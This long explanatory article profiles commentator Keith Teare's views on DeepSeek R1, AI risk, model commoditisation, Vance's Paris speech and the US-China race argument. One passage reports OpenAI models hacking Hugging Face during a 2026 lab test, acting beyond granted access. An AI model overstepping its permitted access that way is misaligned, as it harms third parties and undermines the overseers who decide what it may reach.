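# Keith Teare on DeepSeek, China and the US-China AI Race

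## Who Keith Teare is and how he sees AI

Keith Teare is a British-American technology entrepreneur and investor. He writes *That Was The Week*, a weekly newsletter about technology, start-ups and venture capital, and discusses each edition with the broadcaster Andrew Keen on Keen's podcast. He is a commentator, not an AI researcher or an official. His position on China is unusual for Silicon Valley. He is about as optimistic about AI as anyone there, but he does not share the nationalism that often comes with that optimism.

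In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to work through a problem step by step before it answers. R1 was also open-weight, so anyone could download, run and modify its trained parameters. The release put pressure on the American frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable models. It also raised doubts about chip export controls, the US rules that have limited the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China since October 2022. Such controls dealt mostly with hardware and first covered AI models themselves in June 2026, according to *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer. Teare has commented on most of these developments, usually within the week.

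### Career and interests

Teare comes from Scarborough, a working-class seaside town in Yorkshire, and studied sociology, according to *Keith Teare*, his CircleID author profile. In the 1990s he was involved in Cyberia, Britain's first internet café, and Easynet, an early internet provider. He then founded RealNames, which let people reach websites by typing ordinary names instead of addresses. RealNames closed in 2002 and blamed Microsoft. Teare wrote afterwards that "Microsoft has the power of life and death over innovation", so his later suspicion of dominant firms has some basis in experience.

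His best-known credit, as co-founder of TechCrunch, is also his most disputed. The technology news site began in June 2005 as a blog by Michael Arrington, then Teare's partner in a holding company called Archimedes Ventures. In *The Real History Of TechCrunch* (2018), a post on his personal blog, Uncrunched, Arrington accused Teare of using the title of founder or co-founder to win work advising cryptocurrency ventures. He wrote that Teare had called the blog a waste of time and never put in money or effort. Teare replied that the two men had split everything in Archimedes 75–25 in his own favour, that TechCrunch fell under that arrangement, and that they later shook hands on 90–10 in Arrington's favour. He admitted that he had not built the site and had advised Arrington against starting it. They settled on "founding shareholder", which fits both accounts reasonably well, but Keen still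 called him a co-founder in *Anthropic Trounces OpenAI with Its Papal Pivot*, the notes to a May 2026 episode of Keen On America.

Teare also founded Archimedes Labs, a Palo Alto incubator that funds and advises very young companies. According to the biography on Keen On America, it has since 2011 backed start-ups later bought by Miro, Dolby and GoDaddy, and it was the "original incubator for TechCrunch", though Arrington would presumably dispute that description.

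Teare's current company is SignalRank, founded in 2021. He is both chief executive and chief technology officer, and the company's algorithms pick start-ups for investment at Series B, usually their second large round of venture funding, according to a company announcement published by Finance Magnates, *SignalRank Announces v4 of Investment Selection Model*. SignalRank has invested in Together AI, the top-ranked company in its model in early 2025, according to SignalRank's *Why our access is improving* (2025). Together AI sells computing power for running open-weight models.

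So Teare has a stake in the industry he writes about. SignalRank does well if AI companies in general do well, which is a reason to discount his views somewhat when he argues that AI is harmless or that regulators should back off. His interest in the contest between American and Chinese models is less simple. Cheap open-weight models from any country help start-ups that build on them and a company like Together AI that hosts them, but they hurt a frontier lab trying to charge high prices. DeepSeek is therefore perhaps less of a worry for an investor in young companies than for an OpenAI shareholder.

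### The newsletter, the show and Keen's notes

Teare's views reach the public in three forms, and they are not equally reliable as evidence of what he thinks.

Teare (2025) describes his newsletter, *That Was The Week*, as an "editorialized and curated" look at the week in technology and venture investing. Each edition opens with his own editorial, followed by articles by other people. Only the editorial is a safe guide to his opinion. He told new readers in *That Was The Week* (2024) that he picks articles because they interest him and that they often include "things I entirely disagree with", so a link to an article about China is not an endorsement of it.

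Some episodes of Teare's weekly conversation with Keen have transcripts. His wording in them is loose, as live talk tends to be, and the transcription is rough. The February 2025 transcript, for example, has "DeepSea" for DeepSeek and "Single Rank" for the name of his own company.

For many episodes, and for most of 2026, the main public text is Keen's episode notes. Keen, a technology sceptic whose first well-known book was *The Cult of the Amateur*, writes them with a good deal of teasing. They usually open with a quotation from Teare and then paraphrase him in Keen's more colourful language. The paraphrases are useful, but a phrase in them may well be Keen's rather than Teare's.

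### Growth as the test of progress

Teare gave the clearest account of his economic beliefs on 15 February 2025, in an episode of Keen On America (2025) published with a full transcript. J.D. Vance, the US vice-president, had just spoken at the AI summit in Paris, and Teare had called the speech "a breath of fresh air". Keen asked how a man with a background in "left-wing communist activism" had come to this view.

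Teare was active in British anti-racist campaigns from 1979. In 1988 Penguin published his book on racist violence, *Under Siege*, under the pen name Keith Tompson, because the far right was targeting activists. He told Keen that he no longer likes the labels, which he sees as an attempt to fit a modern story into "an old set of boxes", but he did not say that he had changed sides. He also said that Vance was an economic progressive because Vance wanted the economy to grow.

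This view rests on two claims. The first is that technological innovation raises GDP, a belief he credited to Vance's camp and plainly shares. The second, in his own words, is "I believe GDP and social good are correlated." On this argument, anyone who wants people to live well must support growth. Keen objected that by this standard everyone is a progressive. Teare answered that not many people can actually deliver it, and pointed to Europe, where he put GDP per head as low as $35,000, against $85,000 in America. His European figure is too low for the EU as a whole, where GDP per head was a little above $40,000 in 2024 at market exchange rates, but the gap is large.

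Later in the episode Keen compared effective accelerationism, the Silicon Valley movement to speed up technology, with effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good with charity. Teare allowed that the two might want the same thing, provided growth came first and a better life followed from it. He thought the altruists wanted to get there through good deeds instead.

Teare's view of AI also rests on a long view of history. He sees civilisation as a single arc of human progress, broadly linear over the past two hundred years, according to Keen in *That Sounds Incredibly Boring*. The historian Patrick Wyman disagreed, arguing that civilisations are plural and that their histories are full of failure and unintended consequences.

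The growth argument is hard to fault as a claim about averages, since people in richer countries mostly do live longer and have better schools. It is much weaker as a claim about who benefits from a particular technology, because GDP can rise while most of the gain goes to a few shareholders. Teare knows this. In July 2026 he proposed a "human wealth fund", modelled on Norway's, that would give the public an ownership share in what AI produces, according to Keen On's *Kill Bill or Kill Keith*. He does not expect companies to spread the gains themselves. "I don't look to companies to be moral guides," he said in Keen On America's May 2026 episode; they should grow and make a profit, and moral guidance is a job for politics. But in Keen's account of the same conversation, Teare also finds politics massively disappointing. This leaves a gap in his argument, because he relies on political institutions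 to turn growth into social good and does not think they are up to it.

### AI as a tool without a will

Teare's other belief is that AI itself is benign. "Let's just say it out loud," he said in the spring of 2026. "AI is not dangerous." The remark gave the Keen On episode *Let's Just Say It Out Loud* its title. Keen explains in the episode that a 45-minute video from *The Economist* about how to control the five men who run AI prompted it. Teare thought this was the wrong subject, like judging a film by its leading actor's personality.

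Keen's notes to that episode expand the claim to "not a little, not potentially, not in the wrong hands". The last part can't be quite right as a report of Teare's view, because he does see danger in the wrong hands. Within weeks he was quoted directly as saying "The dangers are human, not AI", and he went on to say that the danger lies in how people use AI.

The second quotation comes from Teare's May 2026 exchange with Jonathan Rauch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Rauch had five groups of worries, which Keen lists in Keen On's *Can Keith Teare Convince Jonathan Rauch That AI Is Benign*: lost jobs, political upheaval, damage to mental health and cognition, malicious actors, and an AI that becomes conscious, sets its own agenda and kills everyone.

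Teare conceded a lot about jobs. He expects significant disruption in the short term and thinks white-collar services such as legal work, accounting and junior consulting are already disappearing. He insisted that work will remain even after jobs disappear. He then needs to explain who will pay for that work, and the wealth fund is the closest he comes to an explanation.

Teare's response on political upheaval was closer to a complaint about politicians, none of whom, according to Keen, is discussing what comes after the jobs are gone. Similarly, Teare said later the same month that people turn to populists because they care about the future and cannot find politicians they trust. He sees this as a symptom of political failure, not a cure for it.

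Keen's short summary on Keen On includes no specific reply from Teare about mental health and cognition. Teare's general rule, that "the dangers are human," would attribute these dangers to the people who design and use chatbots. But someone may become dependent on a chatbot without anyone having meant them harm, so the rule fits awkwardly unless it covers careless design as well as bad intent.

Teare's view easily accounts for malicious actors, since they are his own example of where danger comes from, and he and Rauch agreed that irresponsible people are the main worry. But this agreement supports his side less than it might seem to, because danger from a tool's users is the ordinary reason for regulating access to it. Governments license explosives, for example, even though nobody believes explosives have a will of their own.

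Most of the argument was about the last worry, an AI with an agenda. Teare argued that a language model trains on words, turns them into a graph of probabilities about which word goes with which, and produces its answer one word at a time. He said it has no awareness or plan and is no cleverer than a calculator, only bigger and faster. Rauch replied that intelligence emerges from the brain even though its neurons are dumb. Teare then said that, whatever the system is, it can do only what people allow. In Keen's version of the metaphor, AI sits in a prison where humans decide what the doors are, so it can send email only if they give it access to email.

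The calculator comparison is weak. Current models also learn from images and sound, and developers train reasoning models partly by rewarding correct answers, so "only words" is out of date. Models produce text one word at a time, but the process behind it could still be complicated. Teare's own experience also counts against the comparison. That same month he told Keen that Claude, Anthropic's model, had rebuilt a valuation workflow at SignalRank in an hour, which would have taken days by hand. And a system can do damage while pursuing a task without being conscious, so disproving consciousness would not answer Rauch's worry.

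The prison argument is the better one, because it is about control and can be checked. An incident two months later counts against it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a lab test. Keen relates in Keen On that Teare took the incident as a point in favour of self-policing, since OpenAI caught, stopped and reported it faster than any regulator could have. He may be right, but Hugging Face had not given anyone that access, so the humans who decide what access to grant can still be wrong about what they have granted.

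### Fear as a business and as a campaign

If AI is harmless in itself, Teare needs some other explanation for why so many people are afraid of it. He has several.

His mildest explanation is that new technology frightens decent people. He told Keen that most of AI's "enemies" are "good people", authors and workers caught up in a huge change, and that he had seen the same reaction before. When he opened his internet café in 1994, the BBC only wanted to ask about online pornography. His less charitable explanation, which he gave to Rauch, is that whenever a big technological change is ambiguous, somebody builds a business on the ambiguity. He cited nuclear power and climate change as earlier cases, but conceded that the fears would not sell if they were not reasonable. Climate change is an odd example, because the warnings about it were right.

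Teare also treats the warnings of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as a sales pitch for government backing. More broadly, he accuses the frontier labs of inviting government control to protect their lead, a case of regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to shut out competitors.

The strongest version comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who researches media coverage of technology. She argues that an organised "panic campaign" is spreading the idea of an AI apocalypse. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she traces the talk of AI risk to the rationalist and effective altruist communities. Teare took her claim seriously enough to devote a whole edition of the newsletter to it. Keen was less sure, and noted that Silicon Valley likes conspiracy theories, particularly about itself. Weiss-Blatt joined them partway through the episode, and afterwards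 Keen admitted on Keen On America that her analysis "isn't entirely absurd".

That seems about right. Weiss-Blatt has documented hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation or a moratorium, and David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advises President Trump, used her research to argue that a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI, according to Fortune's *Why do people hate AI* (2025). The funding and the organisations exist, but that doesn't show that they caused the distrust, since people have jobs to worry about and can form their own views. The funding also doesn't show that the warnings are false. Teare makes money if people are optimistic about AI, but his arguments should still be judged on their merits, and so should the other side's.

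Teare also has an explanation for the distrust that doesn't depend on a campaign. In the spring of 2026, he cited Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, and argued that America is the country that trusts AI least. He blamed the media, but he also thought Americans had good reason to be pessimistic about their economic prospects, and that this pessimism made them receptive to bad news about AI. In his view, the Chinese trust AI more because they have watched their economy grow and expect to benefit from the next technology too, not because their government tells them to.

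## The DeepSeek shock of January 2025 and who stood to lose

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It roughly matched o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model, at a small fraction of the price.

DeepSeek's own tests put R1 close to OpenAI's o1. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, reported that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, against 79.2% for o1. The two were also about level on programming contests. o1 stayed ahead on graduate-level science questions, by 75.7% to 71.5%, and well ahead on short factual questions, by 47% to 30%. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to reach from mainland China, so the test conditions may have differed. Users also seemed to find the models close. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, R1 tied for first place with o1 and a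 Google model within days, in rankings adjusted for writing style.

The training method was fairly simple. DeepSeek gave the model problems with checkable answers and rewarded it when the final answer was right, without prescribing how to reach it. An early version called R1-Zero raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its answers grew longer as it learned to check its work. DeepSeek then added further stages to make the output readable and useful for ordinary tasks. It published the method in some detail, so competitors could copy it.

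DeepSeek also gave away R1's weights under the permissive MIT licence. It did not release the training data, as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out, so R1 was not fully open source. Customers could also pay DeepSeek to run R1, and were charged by the token, the word fragment in which models read and write. A million tokens of output cost $2.19 from R1 and $60 from o1, about 27 times as much, according to *Three Takeaways from DeepSeek's Big Week*, a letter from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) concludes that price set R1 apart more than capability did, which seems right given how close the test scores were.

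### What the $6 million paid for

DeepSeek's training cost caused at least as much alarm. The company had apparently trained its model for less than $6 million, while American companies were planning to spend tens of billions on data centres.

The figure is real, but it is for V3, the general-purpose model from December 2024 on which DeepSeek built R1. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives $5.576 million. About 96% of that went to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

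Turning V3 into R1 cost very little more. Guo and colleagues put the added cost at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental rate, a figure DeepSeek published only later in 2025. Together with V3's cost, that comes to about $5.9 million, so the popular claim about R1 happened to be close to correct.

But the total leaves out most of what it costs to run an AI company. The V3 report explicitly excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers change or remove one part of a design to see what it contributes. The total also omits salaries and the cost of serving users. The rent it includes is hypothetical, since DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 chips that would have cost tens of millions of dollars to buy. V3 may also have learned from OpenAI's models at no cost to DeepSeek. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in V3's training data contained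 many answers written by those models, though they say they did not add such material on purpose.

*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1* repeats an estimate that DeepSeek's V3 cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models. That ratio is fair only if both figures cover a single training run, and the large sums people quote for American labs often include much more. DeepSeek was impressively efficient, but $6 million would not have covered building a competitor to OpenAI from nothing.

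### The sell-off and the Sputnik comparison

Investors reacted on Monday 27 January, a week after the release. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies rely on, fell about 17% and lost nearly $600 billion in value. It was the largest one-day loss for any company in US history, Nusca (2025) reported in Fortune, and other chipmakers had double-digit falls. Nvidia was better able to absorb the loss than most companies. *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap as Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* (McKenna, 2025) reports that it had gained nearly $3 trillion over the previous three years.

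Investors who sold reasoned that if good models need fewer chips, AI companies will buy fewer chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in February that investors had got it wrong (Nolan, 2025, *Jensen Huang says investors got it wrong over DeepSeek stock selloff*). Huang had an interest in saying so, but people with less at stake agreed. Every, a technology newsletter, noted at the time that many well-informed observers saw little reason for demand to drop.

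The day before the crash, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked America in October 1957. The phrase spread quickly, though commentators disagreed about whether it fitted. In *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, Zakaria thought R1 was in some ways the bigger event. Sputnik came from a state space programme, and few people believed the Soviet economy as a whole was ahead of America's, whereas DeepSeek was a private company competing in an industry Americans assumed they led.

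Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, replied that the Sputnik analogy revealed more about American neuroses than about DeepSeek. In his view, Silicon Valley was frightened because R1 had stripped AI of its mystique. A more practical objection is that DeepSeek published its methods, so any American lab could use them, whereas the Soviet Union did not share its rocket designs. There was also a dispute about what R1 meant for chip export controls, but RUSI's *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* pointed out that DeepSeek had obtained its H800s before the controls covered them.

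The objection about published methods is hard to answer. Sputnik alarmed Americans because it showed an ability they lacked, whereas OpenAI had released o1 before R1 appeared. Zakaria is right that R1 disproved a comfortable assumption about how far behind China was, but misjudging China's lag is less serious than being overtaken.

Keen put "Sputnik" in the title of that week's episode with Teare, though his notes don't record whether Teare accepted the comparison. On 15 February, when the two discussed new products from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, Teare said, "We've seen a major acceleration of product roadmaps and plans." He thought this was mainly a response to "the DeepSea news" (the Keen On America transcript's spelling of DeepSeek). Keen suggested that DeepSeek had been a "one-week wonder" that stimulated change in others. By then Teare was not especially impressed by R1 itself, and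 he rated Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, as at least as good.

He was probably at least partly right about the acceleration. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had responded to R1 by promising to "pull up some releases". But some of the work was under way before R1 was released. OpenAI had shown o3, its successor to o1, in December 2024.

### Two forecasts about who would lose

Teare made his main forecast in the last week of January. Keen's notes to episode 2324 of the show, *Why we need some Sputnik Thinking on Wealth Redistribution*, record it in Keen's words. Teare held that commoditisation, in which rival products become interchangeable and compete mainly on price, was probably inevitable in AI, but he did not think this undermined the value of OpenAI or Anthropic. He expected the real victims to be Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, because they were struggling to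 make money from AI.

This is a surprising combination. If models become a commodity, the obvious losers are the companies that sell models.

A small example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that a lab sells 1 million batches of output a month, each of a million tokens, for $10 a batch. It takes in $10 million. Each batch needs one hour on a chip, which costs the lab $4, so it has $6 million left for research, salaries and profit. Now a competitor offers an equally good model for $1. If the lab matches that price and changes nothing else, it loses $3 on every batch, and attracting more customers only makes the loss bigger. So it also has to copy the competitor's methods. Say that it succeeds, and a batch now needs a tenth of an hour on a chip and costs 40 cents. The outcome then depends on how much more people use the model once it is cheap:

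| Batches sold per month | Lab's revenue | Left after chip costs | Chip-hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million, before the price cut | $10 million | $6 million | 1 million |
| 1 million, after it | $1 million | $0.6 million | 100,000 |
| 5 million, after it | $5 million | $3 million | 500,000 |
| 10 million, after it | $10 million | $6 million | 1 million |
| 20 million, after it | $20 million | $12 million | 2 million |

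Use has to grow tenfold before the lab is back where it started. The same goes for the chipmaker, and any growth beyond that leaves both better off than before. (If the lab had cut its price by accepting a thinner margin, with no gain in efficiency, chip demand would rise with any growth in use at all.)

A firm that uses models inside another product is in a much better position. If it buys 100,000 batches a month, its bill falls from $1 million to $100,000, and it needs no extra customers to benefit. It keeps the $900,000 until competitors with the same saving force it to cut prices.

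The bottom row of the table describes what economists call the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invoked it during the sell-off and predicted that AI use would "skyrocket". Reasoning models make such growth more likely because they write out their reasoning at length, which uses more tokens per question.

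The natural forecast from these numbers is the opposite of Teare's, and several people made it. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI and Anthropic had only "momentary advantages" and that open models were outmanoeuvring both of them. William Falcon, whose company Lightning AI helps customers run open models, imagined businesses no longer using OpenAI at scale. The DeepLearning.AI letter predicted that the gains would go to companies that build applications on cheap models. Meta, Google and Microsoft all fit that description, because they can put AI into products that already have billions of users. Microsoft quickly added R1 to Azure AI Foundry, its cloud platform for building AI applications, on 29 January. Investors seem to have agreed about Meta, whose shares rose about 2% on the day Nvidia's crashed.

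Keen's notes give Teare's conclusion without much of the argument, but there is a reasonable case for it. The table assumes that the competitor's model is just as good. If a lab keeps a clear lead, it needn't match the lowest price, and it can still use DeepSeek's published methods to cut its own costs. Teare expected OpenAI to keep its lead. In the February transcript, he predicted that its next model would probably remain the best across a range of tasks, and said, "I don't see that anything bad is going to happen to OpenAI." R1 may even have helped OpenAI find customers by showing many people who had only tried weak free chatbots what a reasoning model could do.

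Meta had no comparable income from AI. It gave its Llama models away, and DeepSeek was now giving away a better model. Three days before the crash, Meta had announced $60–65 billion of capital spending for 2025, much of it for AI. Alphabet worried instead that people would ask chatbots the questions they used to type into Google.

The weak point is the phrase about struggling to make money from AI. Meta and Alphabet mostly sell advertising, and they use AI to choose which posts and adverts people see. A company that earns little from selling models loses little when their price falls. It may have wasted money building its own, but only once, and cheaper AI then helps the rest of its business.

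### How the forecasts turned out

Each forecast was right about the winners and wrong about the losers.

OpenAI's revenue rose from about $3.7 billion in 2024 to about $13 billion in 2025. Investors valued it at $157 billion in October 2024 and at $500 billion a year later. Anthropic grew faster, from annualized revenue of about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $14 billion by February 2026. A funding round that month valued it at $380 billion, up from $61.5 billion in March 2025. A revenue projection of $34.5 billion for 2027, which Keen had called speculative when he and Teare discussed it, now looked plausible. So Teare was right that DeepSeek would not destroy the value of the two labs, and Moorhead and Falcon were too pessimistic. Higher valuations did not mean the labs were profitable, though. OpenAI was still spending far more than it earned, and its valuation depended on investors'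 hopes.

Alphabet was not a victim either. Its revenue grew 15% in 2025 to just over $400 billion, and its market value, about $2.4 trillion before the crash, passed $4 trillion in January 2026. Teare's forecast was a little closer on Meta. Meta's revenue grew 22% to about $201 billion, but its shares ended 2025 only about 2% above their level just before the crash, partly because investors worried about its AI spending. That worry is related to Teare's, but Meta was far from being a casualty of DeepSeek.

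Nvidia ended up in the bottom row of the table. Its revenue rose from about $130 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025 to about $216 billion in the next one, and in October 2025 it became the first company worth $5 trillion. Spyglass, a technology newsletter, later called the episode "more of a hiccup", though it acknowledged that it had been a useful wake-up call.

The rival forecast was wrong about the labs because it treated AI models as one product. The price of any given level of ability collapsed, and in that sense Teare's commoditisation happened. But the best models kept improving, and customers were willing to pay for the improvement. Low prices did not remain the rule even for Chinese developers. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from 2026, was not the cheap substitute that R1 had been, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. Teare's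 two claims looked contradictory in January 2025, but they are compatible if cheap and premium models can both sell.

Teare was wrong about which companies would be hurt. In February 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic launched systems in which teams of AI agents work together, investors dumped shares of older software companies such as Adobe, Salesforce and Workday. Keen On America reported that some were calling it a trillion-dollar sell-off. These companies build applications, so in theory cheap models should have helped them. But investors feared that customers would use the labs' agents instead and stop paying for the applications. Teare had already done something similar, telling Keen that OpenAI's agents were better than the software he had written for himself and that he was retiring it.

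## Vance's Paris speech, the race with China and safety rules

On 11 February 2025, three weeks after DeepSeek released R1, J.D. Vance told political leaders at the AI Action Summit in Paris that he had not come to discuss AI safety, which had been the subject of the first summit in the series in 2023. "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity," he said, as GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) reports.

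Vance promised that American AI would remain the world's standard, that the Trump administration would avoid heavy regulation and ideological bias, and that AI would make workers more productive without replacing them. In the full text, lmmx's *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (2025), he also complained at length about European law, saying that some small firms block European users because complying with the EU's privacy rules costs too much. He advised politicians to be suspicious when a dominant company asks for safety rules, since the rules might mainly protect that company. Near the end he acknowledged that safety still mattered, but he wanted governments to concentrate on the opportunity. China, India and France signed the summit's closing declaration, but the United States and Britain did not.

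Teare told Keen that Vance had said nothing new by American standards, but he called the speech "a breath of fresh air" because of where Vance gave it. In Europe, Teare said, the main discussion was still about how dangerous AI is and how to control it, and the resulting rules kept most American AI products from launching there. He liked that Vance had said this to the regulators' faces.

Keen asked why an "America First" politician would want to help Europe. Teare answered that Vance wanted Europe to open up so that American companies could sell to it, as Amazon and Google had done. He called the speech "an economic speech masquerading as a policy speech", according to Keen On America. He also doubted that Vance expected any European company to compete. If so, Europe would have to gain as a customer using better tools, which is possible but much less than Vance was offering.

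### Delayed products and poorer Europeans

Teare was partly right about the delays. Apple kept its AI features off iPhones in the EU until the spring of 2025, months after their American release, and OpenAI's video generator Sora reached the EU more than two months late. But "most" is too strong, because Europeans could already use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on the day Vance spoke.

Safety rules were also not the main cause. The first bans under the EU's AI Act had taken effect only nine days earlier, and the Act does not require companies to get a chatbot approved before launch. Apple blamed a competition law, the Digital Markets Act, and Meta delayed its AI assistant after a dispute with privacy regulators. Critics of European regulation in general can fairly cite these cases, but the cases are weak evidence about AI safety rules.

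Teare's other evidence was the gap in GDP per head, and he said that Europe had been getting the opposite of growth for a decade. His American figure is about right, but the $35,000 he gave for Europe may be adjusted for inflation, unlike the American one. At market exchange rates, the EU was last near $35,000 in 2020, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for the European Union*. Trading Economics' *GDP per capita* gives $34,860 for 2024, apparently in constant prices, which remove inflation by using an earlier year's dollars. On what looks like the same basis, Trading Economics puts America at $66,683.

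Prices are also lower in much of Europe, so a dollar buys more there. HistorySaid's *European Union*, which republishes World Bank data, puts the EU at $63,585 after adjusting for price differences.

| GDP per head, 2024 | EU | US | EU as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teare's figures | $35,000 | $85,000 | 41% |
| Market exchange rates | $43,305 | $85,810 | 50% |
| Constant prices | $34,860 | $66,683 | 52% |
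| Adjusted for price levels | $63,585 | $85,810 | 74% |

The bottom row is the best guide to how well people live, and on that measure the gap is about a quarter, down from well over half but still large. The EU's economy did grow over the decade, but more slowly than America's, and nearly all of the gap opened before the EU had any law on AI.

### Whether Vance killed the liability directive

Keen then said, apparently drawing on Teare's editorial, that after the speech the EU had dropped its AI liability directive and Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute.

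The European Commission had proposed the directive in September 2022 to help people sue over harm caused by AI. Courts could have ordered companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a company's fault caused the damage unless the company showed otherwise, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

The timing looks suspicious. Vance spoke on a Tuesday, and that evening the Commission published a work programme that listed the AI Liability Directive among the proposals to withdraw (Agence Europe, *European Commission proposes to withdraw its proposal for an AI Liability Directive*, 2025). Datta and Hartmann (2025) reported in *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation* that the Commission added it to the list after criticism at the summit.

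The directive had opponents in Brussels, though. Bertuzzi wrote that evening in *AI developers, users see EU's AI liability law dropped* (2025) that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had pushed hard for the withdrawal, while the commissioner responsible for the file was not very committed to defending it. Virkkunen told the Financial Times that the aim was to cut red tape, and the EU denied bowing to American pressure, as Gülen reported in *Europe dials back AI rules and officials deny U.S. influence* (2025). In April she gave members of the European Parliament another reason, saying that each country would have applied the directive in its own way and that she preferred regulations that are the same everywhere (Euronews, 2025).

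The Commission's official explanation was that it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, blamed industry lobbyists, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* (2025). Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) allows that American opposition may have had some influence but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. That seems the most likely explanation. Vance's speech may have prompted the Commission to make a decision it was already close to making, but it doesn't explain why the proposal had been stuck for more than two years. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

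Teare claimed little more than this. He told Keen, "I wouldn't give too much credit just to the speech," and described it as a symptom of a change in the zeitgeist. In any case, the directive would have applied only after an AI system had hurt somebody, so dropping it is an odd win for someone worried about delayed products.

The British change was smaller than it sounded. The institute became the AI Security Institute and stopped working on bias and free speech, but it kept testing advanced models for serious dangers.

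### "China is the next America"

In Paris, Vance spoke of authoritarian regimes that export cheap, subsidised technology, "from CCTV to 5G equipment", and warned that working with them "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", according to the clip archive Grabien. He did not name China. He was advising Europeans about whom to buy from, and did not say that America must do without safety rules because China would.

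Teare told Keen that his editorial hadn't really covered the "subplot all around China", or the one about free speech. When Keen wondered whether Europe might now turn to Chinese AI companies, Teare described Vance's warning but did not say whether he agreed with it.

Teare was much clearer when Keen brought up Albert Wenger, a partner at the venture capital firm Union Square Ventures. Wenger liked Vance's attack on regulatory capture but accused those who praised the speech of "mistaking jingoism and wishful thinking for true global leadership". Keen assumed Teare would disagree, but Teare said, "I do agree with him." He had wanted to praise the speech's optimism in its European setting, but he considered the American framing "entirely jingoistic", whereas "AI is entirely global and humanistic". He saw a contradiction in a declining superpower championing progress for its own nation.

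The word "declining" was deliberate. Teare thought America sounded confident because it was weak. He said, "America is the next Europe. China is the next America." In his view, America's military was very strong, but its economy was declining relative to China's, and he saw signs of this in "the tariffs and the anti-Chinese stuff".

This is a fair description of the previous forty years, when China's share of the world economy rose enormously, but it fits recent years less well. At market exchange rates, China's economy fell from about three-quarters the size of America's in 2021 to less than two-thirds in 2024, though it was larger than America's after adjusting for price levels. China's GDP per head was about $13,000, far below the $35,000 that Teare treated as a sign of Europe's failure in the same conversation. By that measure, China is a long way from becoming the next America. Tariffs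 are also poor evidence of decline, since America had some of its highest in the late nineteenth century, when it was overtaking Britain.

Teare also admired China's companies. According to Keen's notes for an undated Keen On America episode about economic bubbles, Teare argued that China, more than America, now had the really disruptive spirit of Silicon Valley. The episode suggests that his remark to Keen was more than a passing provocation. It can't show that his opinion of China rose after the Paris speech, because it dates from May 2025 at the latest and may be older than the speech.

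### The race argument, step by step

Many people in Washington and Silicon Valley do oppose safety rules because of China. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, sets out the reasoning he often hears:

1. America must slow down before it builds a machine intelligence that escapes human control.
2. America can't slow down unless China does.
3. China won't slow down.
4. Therefore America can't slow down.

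The conclusion follows from the two claims about China without the opening claim about danger, which is included because this version of the argument comes from people who wish they could slow down. David Sacks, who does not want to slow down, leaves that claim out. In August 2026 he wrote that a federal agency for AI, which he called "a DMV for AI" after the offices that issue American driving licences, would leave models waiting for approval and "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the ...", as Kahn reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026).

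Teare rejects the opening claim because he thinks AI is benign and sees no reason to slow down. In the February conversation he did not say whether America could safely slow down alone, or whether China would ever do the same. His remarks about American decline might support the view that America has no lead to spare, but he did not draw that conclusion. His reasons for agreeing that America should press ahead are his belief in growth and his suspicion of regulatory capture, so his case against safety rules does not depend on China.

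Sacks could admit that AI is dangerous and still argue that America must keep going, but Teare couldn't do the same with the arguments he used in February, because they depend so heavily on AI being safe.

### Replies to the race argument

Critics of the race argument often begin with who has been making it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the story back to 2017, when OpenAI's Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people at most intellectual work.) One official later decided this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American innovation would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website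 that told Californians a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

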